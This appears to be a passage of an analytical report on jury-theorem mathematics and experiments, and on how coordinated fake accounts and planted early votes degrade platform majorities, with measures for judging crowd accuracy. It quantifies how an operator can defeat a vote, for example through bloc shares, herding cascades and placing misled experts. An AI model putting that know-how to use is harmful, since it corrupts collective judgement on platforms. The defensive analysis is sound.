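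A majority's reliability depends more on how often shared influences push competence below one half than on the size of the correlation. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a single random factor shifts all the voters' judgements together. The factor is normally distributed, so it is occasionally strong enough to make most voters wrong, and the majority's error rate levels off above zero as the committee grows.

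Correlation between votes can make a small group less accurate than a single voter. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) studies juries in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation and there is no further dependence among three or more. If three jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a majority that is right only 57.6 per cent of the time. If the three instead all copied one judgement half of the time and voted independently otherwise, the correlation would be the same, but their majority would be right 62.4 per cent of the time.

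### How much correlation a majority can withstand

In 1992 the economist Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem to correlated votes. As Braha and de Aguiar summarise the result, a majority still outperforms its average member under conditions on mean competence and overall dependence. A limit of this kind follows from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how likely a quantity is to fall a given distance below its mean when only its variance is known. For a large group whose members all have competence *p*, the majority is at least as reliable as one member if the average correlation satisfies

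$$\bar r\le\left(1-\frac{1}{2p}\right)^2$$

The limit is 0.028 at a competence of 0.6 and 0.14 at 0.8. The expression in brackets is the threshold share for always-wrong accounts. In a large crowd, a bloc with a share *f* of the votes produces an average correlation of about *f*², so it satisfies the limit exactly when its share is at or below that threshold. Many other patterns of dependence could exceed the limit without harming the majority, but a bloc that exceeds it is large enough to defeat the majority when it votes wrong.

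*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) allows for dependence among voters. In the standard version of its approach, each voter follows the judgement of a non-voting opinion leader with probability π and his or her own with probability 1 − π. The leader's judgement and each voter's own judgement are both right with probability *p*. A voter's vote is therefore right with probability π + (1 − π)*p* when the leader is right and (1 − π)*p* when the leader is wrong. Averaged over both cases, the probability is still *p*.

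Karge expresses this model in terms of covariance and correlation. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two voters is π². A leader who sways each voter 23 per cent of the time therefore creates the same average correlation as a bloc with 23 per cent of the votes, and in a large crowd has the same effect on the majority.

Karge and colleagues extend the model to voters of unequal competence, some of them malicious, and to leaders of any competence. They measure the group's reliability by Δ*p*, the average probability of approving the correct option minus that of approving its strongest rival. The majority becomes certain to be right as the group grows, provided that

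$$\pi<\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta p+1}$$

With two options and a competence of 0.6, Δ*p* is 0.2 and the limit is one sixth, or 16.7 per cent, the same as for a bloc. Influence below the limit still increases the number of voters needed. By their bound, about 230 voters guarantee a 99 per cent chance of a correct majority when there is no leader, but the same guarantee takes about 1,440 voters when the leader's influence is 10 per cent and about 23,000 when it is 15 per cent.

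Pivato's theorem requires average covariance to approach zero as the group grows, but it sets no limit on covariance in a group of a given size. It also requires each voter's expected vote to point to the correct answer, and it covers many voting rules besides majority voting.

A bloc with a fixed share of the votes violates the covariance condition at every size. Score a correct vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose the operator has competence *s*. Two members of the bloc then have a covariance of *s*(1 − *s*). The proportion of pairs in which both voters belong to the bloc is about *f*², so the average covariance over all pairs approaches

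$$f^2\,s(1-s)$$

For a bloc with 23 per cent of the votes and a competence of 0.6, the average covariance is about 0.013, whether the crowd has a thousand members or a million. If the bloc stayed at 30 accounts while the crowd grew, its share would shrink and the average covariance would approach zero. An operator who wants to keep control therefore has to add accounts in proportion to the number of real users who join.

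Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A bloc with 10 per cent of the votes also violates it, yet when the bloc is wrong, authentic voters with a competence of 0.6 still cast correct votes equal to 54 per cent of the total, so the majority in a large electorate is still right. The condition also doesn't rule out every attack. Accounts that are always wrong have no covariance because their errors never vary, but they fail Pivato's other requirement.

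### The dispute over leaders and shared evidence

A theory that counted all correlation as damage would condemn almost every electorate. Several authors have argued that it should not.

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, points out that the theorem requires voters to be *right* independently of each other, which they can be even if they follow the same leader. In his example, a leader is right 80 per cent of the time, and two voters are each right 60 per cent of the time and agree with the leader 60 per cent of the time. Both voters are right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so they are right independently. Estlund compares them with voters of competence 0.55 who ignore the leader, so deference has raised their competence from 0.55 to 0.6 while leaving them independent in this sense.

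This two-voter example, however, can't extend to a large electorate. The voters are right 62.5 per cent of the time when the leader is right, and 50 per cent when the leader is wrong. Among *n* voters, this difference contributes 0.0025*n*² to the variance of the number of correct votes. If the voters were right independently, the total variance would be only 0.24*n*. With more than 96 voters, that contribution would exceed the total, so some correlation is unavoidable.

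Whether the leader helps then depends on the size of the group. If the voters are otherwise independent, deference raises the chance of a correct majority from 63 to 74 per cent in a group of 11. In a very large electorate, deference lowers that chance from nearly 100 to about 90 per cent, because the majority is no better than a coin toss whenever the leader is wrong. *Are good leaders truly good* similarly concludes that independence can fail when a leader's opinions are reliable, so good leaders may be bad for the group. Kaniovski and Zaigraev describe a model by Mulligan in which a leader's influence makes voters both more competent and more dependent, and unlimited influence is never best for the group.

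Estlund also shows that when voters follow a leader more than half of the time, deference preserves independence only if they are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. Most blind followers fail this condition, because meeting it requires them to "add some wisdom" of their own by choosing well when to disagree. His example is a reader who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten and picks the three exceptions no better than at random. If the editorials are right 70 per cent of the time, that reader is right only 58 per cent of the time, short of the 70 per cent needed.

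Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion should be judged by whether it makes voters more competent on the question, even though it usually makes their votes dependent. If economists exchange data and this makes some hard questions easy, a large panel will be right more often, although its members now agree more. Dietrich and Spiekermann quote the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who distinguishes being persuaded by someone's argument from voting for an option just because that person did.

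Pivato's results on social networks support part of this. The conditions of his theorem still hold when discussion moves people towards the average of their neighbours' opinions, as long as no individual's total influence grows without limit. He warns that the model ignores people's tendency to seek out those who already agree with them.

These arguments show that better judgement can come with more correlation, and that the improvement is sometimes worth it. They give no comparable reason to tolerate a bloc, because its accounts have no judgements of their own to combine with what the operator tells them.

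### Honest followers and an operator's accounts

When honest voters' opinions are correlated, the shared cause usually has some connection to the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish evidential causes of opinion, which are related to the correct answer, from non-evidential ones. A published test result is evidence, even if it misleads everybody who reads it. An operator's instruction to upvote every post by a certain author may have nothing to do with the posts' quality, and the operator may even issue it because the posts are bad.

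People who read the same report still judge it partly for themselves. One reader notices that the test had only a few subjects, while another knows the product. Their votes still differ, and those differences provide information about the question. Accounts run by one operator vote as instructed, so once the instruction is known, their votes provide no further information. Each additional account only gives the operator's judgement more weight in the count.

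A leader normally has to persuade each new follower, who may stop listening after a few bad recommendations. An operator can add accounts without persuading anyone and use them on the questions where they will change the result.

These differences need not appear in the votes. Suppose 30 subscribers to a newsletter trust its reviews completely and vote as it recommends. An operator who reads the same newsletter could make 30 accounts vote the same way. The two voting records would be identical, and so would the harm to the majority. If the newsletter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 66 per cent of the time in both cases. The subscribers are still authentic voters, because they believe what they vote for.

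Even between two accounts, frequent agreement can come from either competence or correlation. Two independent voters who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on about 90 per cent of questions. Two accounts that are each right only 60 per cent of the time agree about as often if their correctness has a correlation of 0.8. Estlund notes that when two voters often agree with a leader, one of them may be following the other voter instead.

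Someone who knew the correct answers could distinguish the experts from the copies, but platforms rarely know those answers. Pivato stresses that his condition concerns the covariance of errors, and without the answers a platform can measure only the covariance of votes. Honest voters' votes are correlated because they respond to the same truth. If three quarters of posts are good, the votes of two independent people with a competence of 0.8 have a correlation of about 0.30. A method that looked for blocs and treated that correlation as suspicious would be most likely to flag the voters who judge best.

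## How false votes change the votes of real people

The thresholds so far assume that false votes don't change the real ones. If people see a running total before they vote, or if the total determines how many people see a post, a false vote can do harm both by being counted and by changing real votes.

If seeing the false votes lowers real voters' competence even modestly, from 0.6 to 0.55, the threshold for always-wrong accounts falls from 16.7 to 9.1 per cent of all votes. If real voters' competence on a post falls below one half, a large crowd will probably get that post wrong even if the platform later deletes every false vote, because the real votes that the false ones influenced remain.

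In economic models of herding, a few false votes can mislead every later voter. Braha and de Aguiar credit Bikhchandani and colleagues with showing in 1992 that people who vote in turn may rationally ignore their own evidence and follow an early lead. Suppose each voter has private evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time, sees all the earlier votes and believes they are honest. An operator casts the first two votes, both wrong. Even if the next voter's evidence is right, it is one piece of evidence against what look like two, so the rational choice is to vote wrong. The voter after that knows that the previous one would have followed the lead regardless, so learns nothing from that vote and has the same reason to vote wrong. The same reasoning applies to every later honest voter, so they all vote wrong, however many there are.

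*Optimising Collective Accuracy Among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition* (Mann, 2022) likewise describes how rational people who learn from each other's choices end up with strongly correlated votes. Real users may trust their own judgement more than these models assume, or may suspect that early votes are fake, so experiments are needed to measure how much a false vote sways them.

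### Planting a single vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how false votes affect real ones on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. Of the 101,281 comments, 95,290 were in the control group, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. About 6,000 therefore received an artificial vote.

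A false upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25 per cent on average. Because the researchers assigned the votes at random, comments with and without a false vote were equally good on average, so the false vote must have caused the difference. But the researchers had no independent measure of quality, so the experiment measures how far a false vote shifts the total, not how often it makes a majority wrong.

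The shift was small in absolute terms. UPI (2013) reported a total of 308,515 ratings, about three per comment, so a 25 per cent increase amounts to less than one extra vote. A shift of that size could still change the result on a comment with so few votes.

False downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other users to correct them with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). On that site it was therefore easier to promote a bad comment than to bury a good one. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that a general habit of upvoting on the site might explain the asymmetry. False upvotes had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

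A false upvote could change the total by changing people's opinions or by changing who votes. Taylor reports little evidence that the planted votes attracted a different type of voter, and concludes that at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

For a rough estimate of the effect on the threshold, suppose that a bad post would receive 40 upvotes for every 60 downvotes, a competence of 0.6. If a false upvote made every later viewer 32 per cent more likely to upvote and left downvotes unchanged, the post would receive 52.8 upvotes for every 60 downvotes. Competence would fall to 0.53, and the threshold for always-wrong accounts would fall from 16.7 to 6 per cent. This probably overstates the effect of one vote, since the experiment measured the 32 per cent increase only for the next viewer.

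*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar test on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. A program randomly gave each one an upvote, a downvote or no vote after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, it recorded the score, excluding its own vote. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11 per cent but had no significant effect on comments. A downvote lowered the score of posts by 5 per cent and of comments by 37 per cent. Unlike users in the earlier experiment, Reddit users did not cancel out the false downvotes.

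Ranking may account for some of the difference. Glenski and Weninger point out that Reddit ranks by score, whereas the site in the earlier experiment ordered comments only by time. A downvoted comment on Reddit moves down the page, where fewer people see it, so it can end up with a lower score even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. The Reddit figures combine the effects of lost visibility and any change of opinion. They also average very uneven scores, because a few posts collect thousands of votes.

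An earlier report on the same experiment, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), estimates that 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors vote. With so few voters, an early vote has more influence on what everyone else sees.

### Experiments with a known answer

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt tested whether influence makes majorities wrong by asking groups questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Some groups voted in turn and saw the earlier votes, while others voted independently. In the first four sessions, the influenced groups reached correct majorities on 21, 17, 19 and 21 of 25 questions, and the independent groups on 24, 24, 21 and 22. The independent groups did better in every session except a later one, which ended in a tie.

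*When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, reports that individual voters became more accurate on average when they could see other votes. As with Estlund's opinion leader, influence can raise average competence and still make the majority vote of a large group less reliable. Suppose it raises competence from 0.6 to 0.75 on the 70 per cent of questions where the early votes favour the right answer, and lowers it to 0.45 on the others. The average voter is then right 66 per cent of the time, but the majority of a large group is right on only 70 per cent of questions instead of nearly all. An operator who controls the early votes can choose the questions on which competence falls.

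In an online follow-up experiment, 100 people took turns answering each question. On easy questions, the group eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, if the first few people were wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 votes. Nobody planted these mistakes, but a false vote that looks honest should have the same effect.

Seeing other people's votes can sometimes help a group. Frey and van de Rijt cite experiments in which it made groups more accurate, and argue that the benefit depends on people voting independently before they see anyone else's vote. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* reports simulations in which influence helped groups that chose by voting.

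Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied numerical estimates instead of votes. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for getting close to the official figure. Between answers, students saw their group's average estimate, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

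Students who saw other estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error, measured against the true figure, did not fall significantly. The truth also moved towards the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. The experiment used the identity

$$\text{average individual error}=\text{collective error}+\text{diversity}$$

where each error is a squared distance from the truth and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If diversity falls and collective error stays the same, individual estimates must be closer to the truth on average. So here too individuals could improve while the group did not.

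Whether influence helps a group also depends on whether its members' estimates start too low or too high. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, reproduced the main results with a simulation of the students who saw the average. A few enormous guesses made that average much too high. When the students estimated the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre, half of them guessed 130 or less, but the average first estimate was 2,644. Seeing such a high average pulls estimates upwards, which helps a group that starts too low and harms one that starts too high.

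False information can accidentally make a group more accurate. In *The impact of incorrect social information*, Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020) secretly added "virtual influencers" who supplied incorrect estimates. Many participants followed them only partly, and false estimates that were too high improved some groups' accuracy by offsetting people's tendency to guess too low. An operator of fake voters who wanted to do damage would supply estimates that were too low.

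*How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) analyzes mathematically how influence changes a group's average when people start with independent and unbiased estimates. The average becomes more accurate when the more accurate members have somewhat more weight than the others, and less accurate when they have less. Bought votes can make a post or an account look popular whether or not it is accurate, so they are likely to shift weight away from the more accurate members.

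### Misleading experts in a network

If voters take their opinions from people they know, an operator may not need to reach most of them directly. *How Robust is the Wisdom of the Crowds?* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) models a network in which a minority are experts with first-hand knowledge of a question, such as critics who have eaten at a new restaurant. Either more than half of the experts are right, or each is right with a probability above one half. Everyone else adopts the majority opinion of the experts among their contacts, and tosses a coin if there is a tie or they know no expert. The model fixes the true answer in advance, and the network is robust if the majority of all opinions almost certainly matches it.

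| Adversary | Who the experts are | Which experts are wrong | When the majority survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance decides | Chance decides | Whenever it survives the weak adversary |
| Weak | Adversary decides | Chance decides | If nobody has contact with too large a fraction of the network |
| Strong | Adversary decides | Adversary decides, within a fixed number | In sufficiently well-connected random networks and expanders |

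The weak adversary's best targets are people with very many contacts. If one person is connected to everybody and there are no other connections, making that person an expert causes the whole network to be wrong whenever that person is wrong. Alon and colleagues note that Facebook's cap on friends seems to satisfy their limit on contacts, but that allowing unlimited followers does not.

The strong adversary can win even where nobody has many contacts. In one example, a tenth of the population are experts, and three quarters of them are right. One eighth of the population live in groups of five who know only each other, and everyone else is isolated. The adversary places one misled expert in each group of five and puts all the correct experts among the isolated people, where they influence nobody. Everyone in the groups of five ends up wrong, and the isolated people who are not experts split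 evenly. In total, 52.5 per cent of the population are wrong, although the adversary misled only 2.5 per cent.

This attack fails in an expander, a network so evenly connected that no large group is cut off from the rest. Most people in an expander know correct and misled experts in roughly their true proportions, so the adversary can't isolate the correct ones. For the shares in this example, the theorem guarantees a correct majority in the best expanders if everybody has at least 674 contacts, though fewer may be enough.

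Alon and colleagues also considered repeated spreading, in which people who have adopted an opinion pass it on to their contacts. This can help or harm the weak adversary, but they conjectured that it could never harm the strong one.

*The Effect of Iterativity on Adversarial Opinion Forming* (Panagiotou and Reisser, 2021) disproved the conjecture that repeated spreading of opinions always helps the adversary, using a specially built network. Under the adversary's best plan, two equal blocks of people form opposite opinions in the first round, and a small remaining group knows no experts. If spreading stops there, the members of this group toss coins, so the wrong side sometimes wins. If it continues, they learn the right answer, because each member's only contact is in the correct block. The counterexample depends on an almost exact tie, so it doesn't show that repeated spreading usually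 protects the truth.

### Zealots and contrarians

Unlike the experts in that model, the ordinary voters in Braha and de Aguiar's July 2026 model have no evidence. They learn only from each other and from "zealots", who never change their vote. Of the zealots, *a* support the correct answer and *b* support the wrong one. At each step, a randomly chosen voter meets a random voter or zealot, copies that person's opinion with probability *c*, and otherwise adopts the opposite opinion, as a contrarian would. After a long campaign, only the ordinary voters' votes count. The model defines one answer as correct, and the truth affects the vote only through the zealots.

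With *n* ordinary voters who can all meet each other, the chance that any one of them ends up right is

$$p=\frac12+\frac{(2c-1)(a-b)}{2\,[\,a+b+2(1-c)(n-1)\,]}$$

Braha and de Aguiar prove that if *p* is above one half, the majority of any odd number of voters is more likely to be right than a single voter is after the campaign. But when the correct side has more zealots and voters copy others more often than they oppose them, the majority is less accurate than it would be if voters had listened only to the zealots.

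Suppose there are three correct zealots and two wrong ones, and every voter always copies someone else. Each voter is right with probability 0.6, but the majority of a very large group is right only 69 per cent of the time. If the voters copied only the zealots, their votes would be independent and the majority would almost certainly be right. If an operator adds one account that always supports the wrong answer, the zealots are evenly split and the majority is right half the time. A second such account reduces this to 34 per cent, even though neither account's vote is counted. Real voters with some evidence of their own should be harder to sway.

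Large groups do even worse if voters sometimes take the opposite view to the person they meet. With three zealots against two and a 1 per cent chance of opposing at each meeting, the majority in a group of 1,001 voters is right about 58 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 50 per cent as the group grows. In a larger group, an opinion passes through more people between a zealot and a voter, and each of them may reverse it, so in a very large group it carries almost no information about what the zealot believed.

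Braha and de Aguiar also simulated 501 voters with about eight contacts each in four standard kinds of network, without using data from real platforms. Majorities were less accurate in networks with a few very well-connected hubs than in random networks, because many voters copied the same hubs and so their votes were more correlated. Majorities did better on a ring, where people know only their neighbours, and in "small-world" networks, which are rings with a few long-distance links. The small-world advantage shrank as the share of long-distance links rose from 1 to 20 per cent. In all four kinds of network, the majority was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than if voters had heard only the zealots.

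A ring offers no such protection against Alon and colleagues' strong adversary. Braha and de Aguiar's zealots reach everybody equally, so the main danger is that errors spread across the whole network, and local contacts limit that spread. The strong adversary chooses where to put the experts, so on a ring it could group the correct ones together and space out the misled ones. With the same shares of experts as before, about 57 per cent of people would be wrong if each person had eight contacts. If each had 40, all still close neighbours, the misled experts would reach nearly everyone outside the correct block, and about 92 per cent would be wrong.

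## Measuring how often a group is right

Group correctness is a theoretical probability. The formulas give it exactly when the voters' competence is known, but researchers can't observe it directly in a real crowd and can only estimate it from repeated votes. Jahn and colleagues use the majority correctness score (MCS), the percentage of voting rounds in which a group's majority was correct. In their simulation, each round is a vote on one post, and a tie counts as an upvote to give the post the benefit of the doubt. Some researchers instead report the complement, called the jury error rate.

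The tie rule matters in close votes. The earlier group of 100 authentic voters and 60 always-wrong accounts tied on about one post in ten. If ties count as upvotes, the group is right on 55.9 per cent of good posts and 46.0 per cent of bad ones, although its members judge both equally well.

### Sampling error

An MCS is an estimate, so it varies by chance from one set of posts to the next. For a group with correctness *g* and *R* independent rounds, the standard error is

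$$\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{R}}$$

The standard error of a score of 75 per cent over 500 rounds is about 1.9 percentage points. Two groups that score 75 and 77 per cent on separate sets of 500 posts may therefore be equally good.

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty, because a group that is wrong on 0.6 per cent of posts still has about a one in twenty chance of getting all 500 right.

The formula understates the standard error if the rounds are not independent. Suppose the 500 posts came from 50 campaigns of ten posts each, and the majority got either all or none of each campaign's posts right. The score would then be only as precise as one from 50 rounds, with a standard error of about 6 points.

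### The base-rate problem

In the simulation by Jahn and colleagues, 75 per cent of posts are good, so a crowd of accounts that upvote everything has an MCS of 75 per cent, even though its votes give no information about the posts. Jahn and colleagues call this figure an artifact.

Separate scores for good and bad posts expose the problem. The crowd that upvotes everything is right on 100 per cent of good posts and 0 per cent of bad ones, an average of 50 per cent. This average is called balanced accuracy:

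$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{correctness on good posts}+\text{correctness on bad posts}}{2}$$

The table compares four crowds. The percentages describe their majorities, not their individual members.

| Crowd | Right on good posts | Right on bad posts | Balanced accuracy | MCS if 75% of posts are good | MCS if 20% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 20% |
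| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Moderately accurate | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 67% |

Where most posts are good, the crowd that upvotes everything gets a higher MCS than one that is right seven times in ten on good and bad posts alike. The lenient crowd's score falls 19 points when it moves to a platform with more bad posts, although its judgement hasn't changed. Error rates for published notes or approved posts have the same weakness. About 12 per cent of the posts that the lenient crowd approves are bad on the first platform, and about 63 per cent on the second.

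Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for choosing between automated judges that label AI responses as, for instance, safe or unsafe. In one of their examples, 8.3 per cent of 1,000 responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76 per cent of the violations and cleared 85 per cent of the other responses. A second caught 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, 90 per cent to 85, because most responses are harmless and it clears more of them, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 81 per cent to 75.

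Their argument also applies to crowds. Suppose a crowd approves a share *s* of good posts and a share *u* of bad ones, and a fraction *x* of all posts are good. It then approves a share *sx* + *u*(1 − *x*) of all posts. If the fraction of good posts rises by Δ*x*, the share it approves rises by

$$(s-u)\,\Delta x$$

The difference *s* − *u* is known as Youden's *J*, and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 0.55 for the lenient crowd, so when the share of good posts rises by 20 percentage points, the share of posts approved rises by 11. It is zero for the crowd that upvotes everything, because its approval rate is the same however many of the posts are good.

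Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2 per cent of the time, and plain accuracy 67.5 per cent. But the best judge was the one that best ranked AI models by how often they broke the rules, a purpose that suits balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy can also hide a difference in how well a group judges good and bad posts. A crowd that is right on 80 per cent of both kinds has the same score as one that is right on all good posts and 60 per cent of bad ones. It is therefore best to report correctness on good posts, correctness on bad posts and their average. The figure for bad posts will usually be the least certain. In 500 rounds with 75 per cent good posts, it is based on only 125 posts, and its standard error can be as high as 4.5 percentage points.

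The base rate also affects the choice of voting rule. Owen and colleagues list even prior odds, meaning both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, among the assumptions of the classical theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that with even odds, majority voting makes the fewest errors possible when voters are independent and equally competent.

If 75 per cent of posts are good, the odds that a post is good start at three to one. If voters have a competence of 0.6, each net downvote divides these odds by 1.5. A post with 50 upvotes and 51 downvotes is still twice as likely to be good as bad, and a rule designed to maximise the MCS would approve it. With only one voter, such a rule would ignore the vote and approve every post, because that scores 75 per cent, while following the vote scores only 60. Adjusting a voting system to raise its MCS may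 therefore just make it more lenient.

### Scores for attacked rounds

Averaging over all rounds also hides rare but successful attacks. In one set of simulations, Jahn and colleagues combined 100 authentic voters with 100 "upvote boosters", their name for accounts that upvote on a shared cue. The table gives the scores they found before removing any accounts, both for all rounds and for attacked rounds alone. The last column follows from the simulation's design.

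| Posts with the cue | MCS, all rounds | MCS, attacked rounds | Right on bad posts, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81.1% | 74.8% | 25% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 75.4% | 50% |
| 10% | 97.6% | 77.2% | 90% |

Even when the group scores 97.6 per cent, it approves every bad post with the cue. If all 100 authentic voters downvote such a post, the result is still a tie, which counts as an upvote. The overall score improves down the table only because the boosters attack less often.

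The scores for attacked rounds are close to 75 per cent because about three quarters of the attacked posts are good, and the majority is right about all of those and none of the bad ones. If the operator had boosted only bad posts, the score would have been zero. Attacked rounds therefore need separate figures for good and bad posts too.

There can be too few attacked rounds for a precise score. The 77.2 per cent in the last row has a standard deviation of 21.5 points between runs. Jahn and colleagues kept only rounds in which the boosters' cue and a second cue were both present. Each cue appeared on 10 per cent of posts, so they appeared together in about five of 500 rounds. Because boosters ignore the second cue, Jahn and colleagues could have kept every round with the boosters' cue. That would have left about 50 rounds and reduced the standard error to about 6 points.

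Rounds without an attack still need to be scored, because a remedy that excludes honest voters can do harm in them. Outside a simulation, it is also hard to tell which rounds were attacked. Investigators can use only the attacks they have discovered, which are probably the clumsier ones.

### When one error costs more than the other

The MCS treats every error alike, but promoting a dangerous hoax may do far more harm than overlooking a good article. Condorcet himself noticed that a jury's two possible errors may have different costs, and thought that they might call for different quorums. Kirstein and v. Wangenheim (2010), in *A Generalized Condorcet Jury Theorem with Two Independent Probabilities of Error*, replace the probability of a correct decision with its expected payoff. Applied to posts, let *G* be the gain from promoting a good post and *L* the loss from promoting a bad one, with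 no gain or loss from leaving a post alone. The expected payoff per post is then

$$W=x\,s\,G-(1-x)\,u\,L$$

Suppose that 75 per cent of posts are good, and compare the lenient crowd with a stricter one that is right on 80 per cent of good posts and 90 per cent of bad ones. The lenient crowd has the higher MCS, at 86.3 per cent against 82.5 per cent. But the strict crowd has the higher payoff whenever the loss from promoting a bad post is more than 1.5 times the gain from promoting a good one. If the loss is more than three times the gain, upvoting everything has a lower payoff than promoting nothing.

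The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general version of this measure as expected decision value. It is the right measure when a platform's operators know how harmful its errors are, but people may disagree about that as much as about the posts.

### Individual competence and votes to flip

Mean individual competence is easy to calculate from voters' records, but it doesn't measure how often the majority is right. It therefore can't show the harm done by a bloc whose members are as competent as everyone else.

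Kirstein and v. Wangenheim show that voters' mean accuracy can mislead even when all voters are honest and independent. Suppose each voter upvotes 90 per cent of good posts and 60 per cent of bad ones. If 75 per cent of posts are good, each voter is right 77.5 per cent of the time. But since most voters upvote either kind of post, the majority of a very large crowd approves nearly everything, and its MCS falls to 75 per cent. If both kinds of error count equally, the best jury has five members and an MCS of about 82 per cent.

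Another measure is the number of added votes needed to flip a result, which is roughly the margin between the two sides. Groups that are right about equally often can differ greatly on this measure. Five independent voters with a competence of 0.9 are right 99 per cent of the time, and 101 with a competence of 0.6 are right 98 per cent of the time. But the average margin is four votes in the small group and about 20 in the large one. Ten added wrong votes would always defeat the group of five, while the group of 101 would still be right 85 per cent of the time.

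An average margin is a poor guide to the closest decisions, which an attacker would target if possible. A more useful figure is the share of correct results that a given number of added votes would overturn. In the group of 101, ten added votes would overturn about 13 per cent of correct results.

The calculation can also give the number of authentic voters a platform needs to withstand an attack of a given size. At an average competence of 0.8, it takes about 167 authentic voters to offset 100 accounts that upvote a bad post. The simulation by Jahn and colleagues fits this estimate. In attacked rounds with 100 boosters, the MCS was 75 per cent with 125 authentic voters and reached 100 per cent with 225.

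### Crowd IQ

Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, scored a group as if it were one person taking an intelligence test. They used the answers of 138 British teenagers to Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test of 60 visual puzzles, each with up to eight possible answers. A group's answer to each puzzle was the one most of its members chose, and the researchers converted the number of correct answers into an IQ using the test's usual tables. Randomly chosen groups of 14 scored about 115, compared with an average of about 100 for individuals, and larger groups scored little better.

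Large crowds drawn from the whole sample usually did worse than their best member, but crowds of people with similar IQs did better than any of their members. However, among participants with IQs between 80 and 90, very large crowds did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because a popular wrong answer to a hard puzzle got more votes than the right one.

Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012), in another paper titled *Crowd IQ*, gave similar puzzles to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. Workers with poor reputations usually gave random answers. Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019), in *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, repeated part of this study with 221 workers. Combining six answers per puzzle gave a score one standard deviation above the population average, a clear benefit but smaller than in the original study. The test may have been too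 easy to register higher scores. Among 50 workers who completed every puzzle, the crowd's score was never distinguishable from its best member's.

Crowd IQ puts groups and individuals on one scale, and always giving the same answer earns few points. But an IQ of 115 means a better score than about 84 per cent of people, not a particular probability of being right. Kosinski and colleagues also warn that a crowd's score has quite different properties from an individual's. In the Mechanical Turk studies, different workers answered different puzzles, so the scores measure a way of recruiting people more than any fixed group. A high score on puzzles is weak evidence that a crowd can recognise a false news report, especially when somebody is paying for wrong votes.

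Bachrach and colleagues also measured each person's contribution to the crowd. A person's "contextual IQ" is how much the crowd's score changes when that person joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Some people with an above-average IQ of 105 had a negative contextual IQ. Selecting voters by their individual records can therefore miss how much they add to the group.

### Finding fake accounts and getting the answer right

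A method that detects most fake accounts may still produce an inaccurate jury. Suppose a crowd has 100 authentic voters and 100 fake accounts that are always wrong, and a detector removes some of the fake accounts but no authentic voters.

| Authentic competence | Fake accounts removed | Accounts classified correctly | Jury right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 80% | 98.9% |
| 0.55 | 90 | 95% | about 46% |

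The detector in the second row is much more accurate, but the ten fake accounts it misses cancel the authentic voters' entire expected lead. In the first row, 40 fake accounts remain, which is fewer than the authentic voters' expected lead of 60.

Jahn and colleagues found the same gap in their simulations. Both selection methods missed 13 per cent of the upvote boosters and still produced juries with a perfect MCS. When false votes were rare, the methods missed 81 and 97 per cent of the "lone wolves" with no loss of correctness, because lone wolves don't coordinate and each was still right on 72 per cent of bad posts.

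The MCS also doesn't measure how many honest users lose their vote. In the same simulations, a jury could exclude 975 of 1,000 honest users without a noticeable drop in the MCS, because 25 are enough. Evaluations of jury selection procedures should therefore report the share of authentic voters excluded as well as the jury's correctness.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often is the group right on this mix of posts? | MCS, with the number of rounds |
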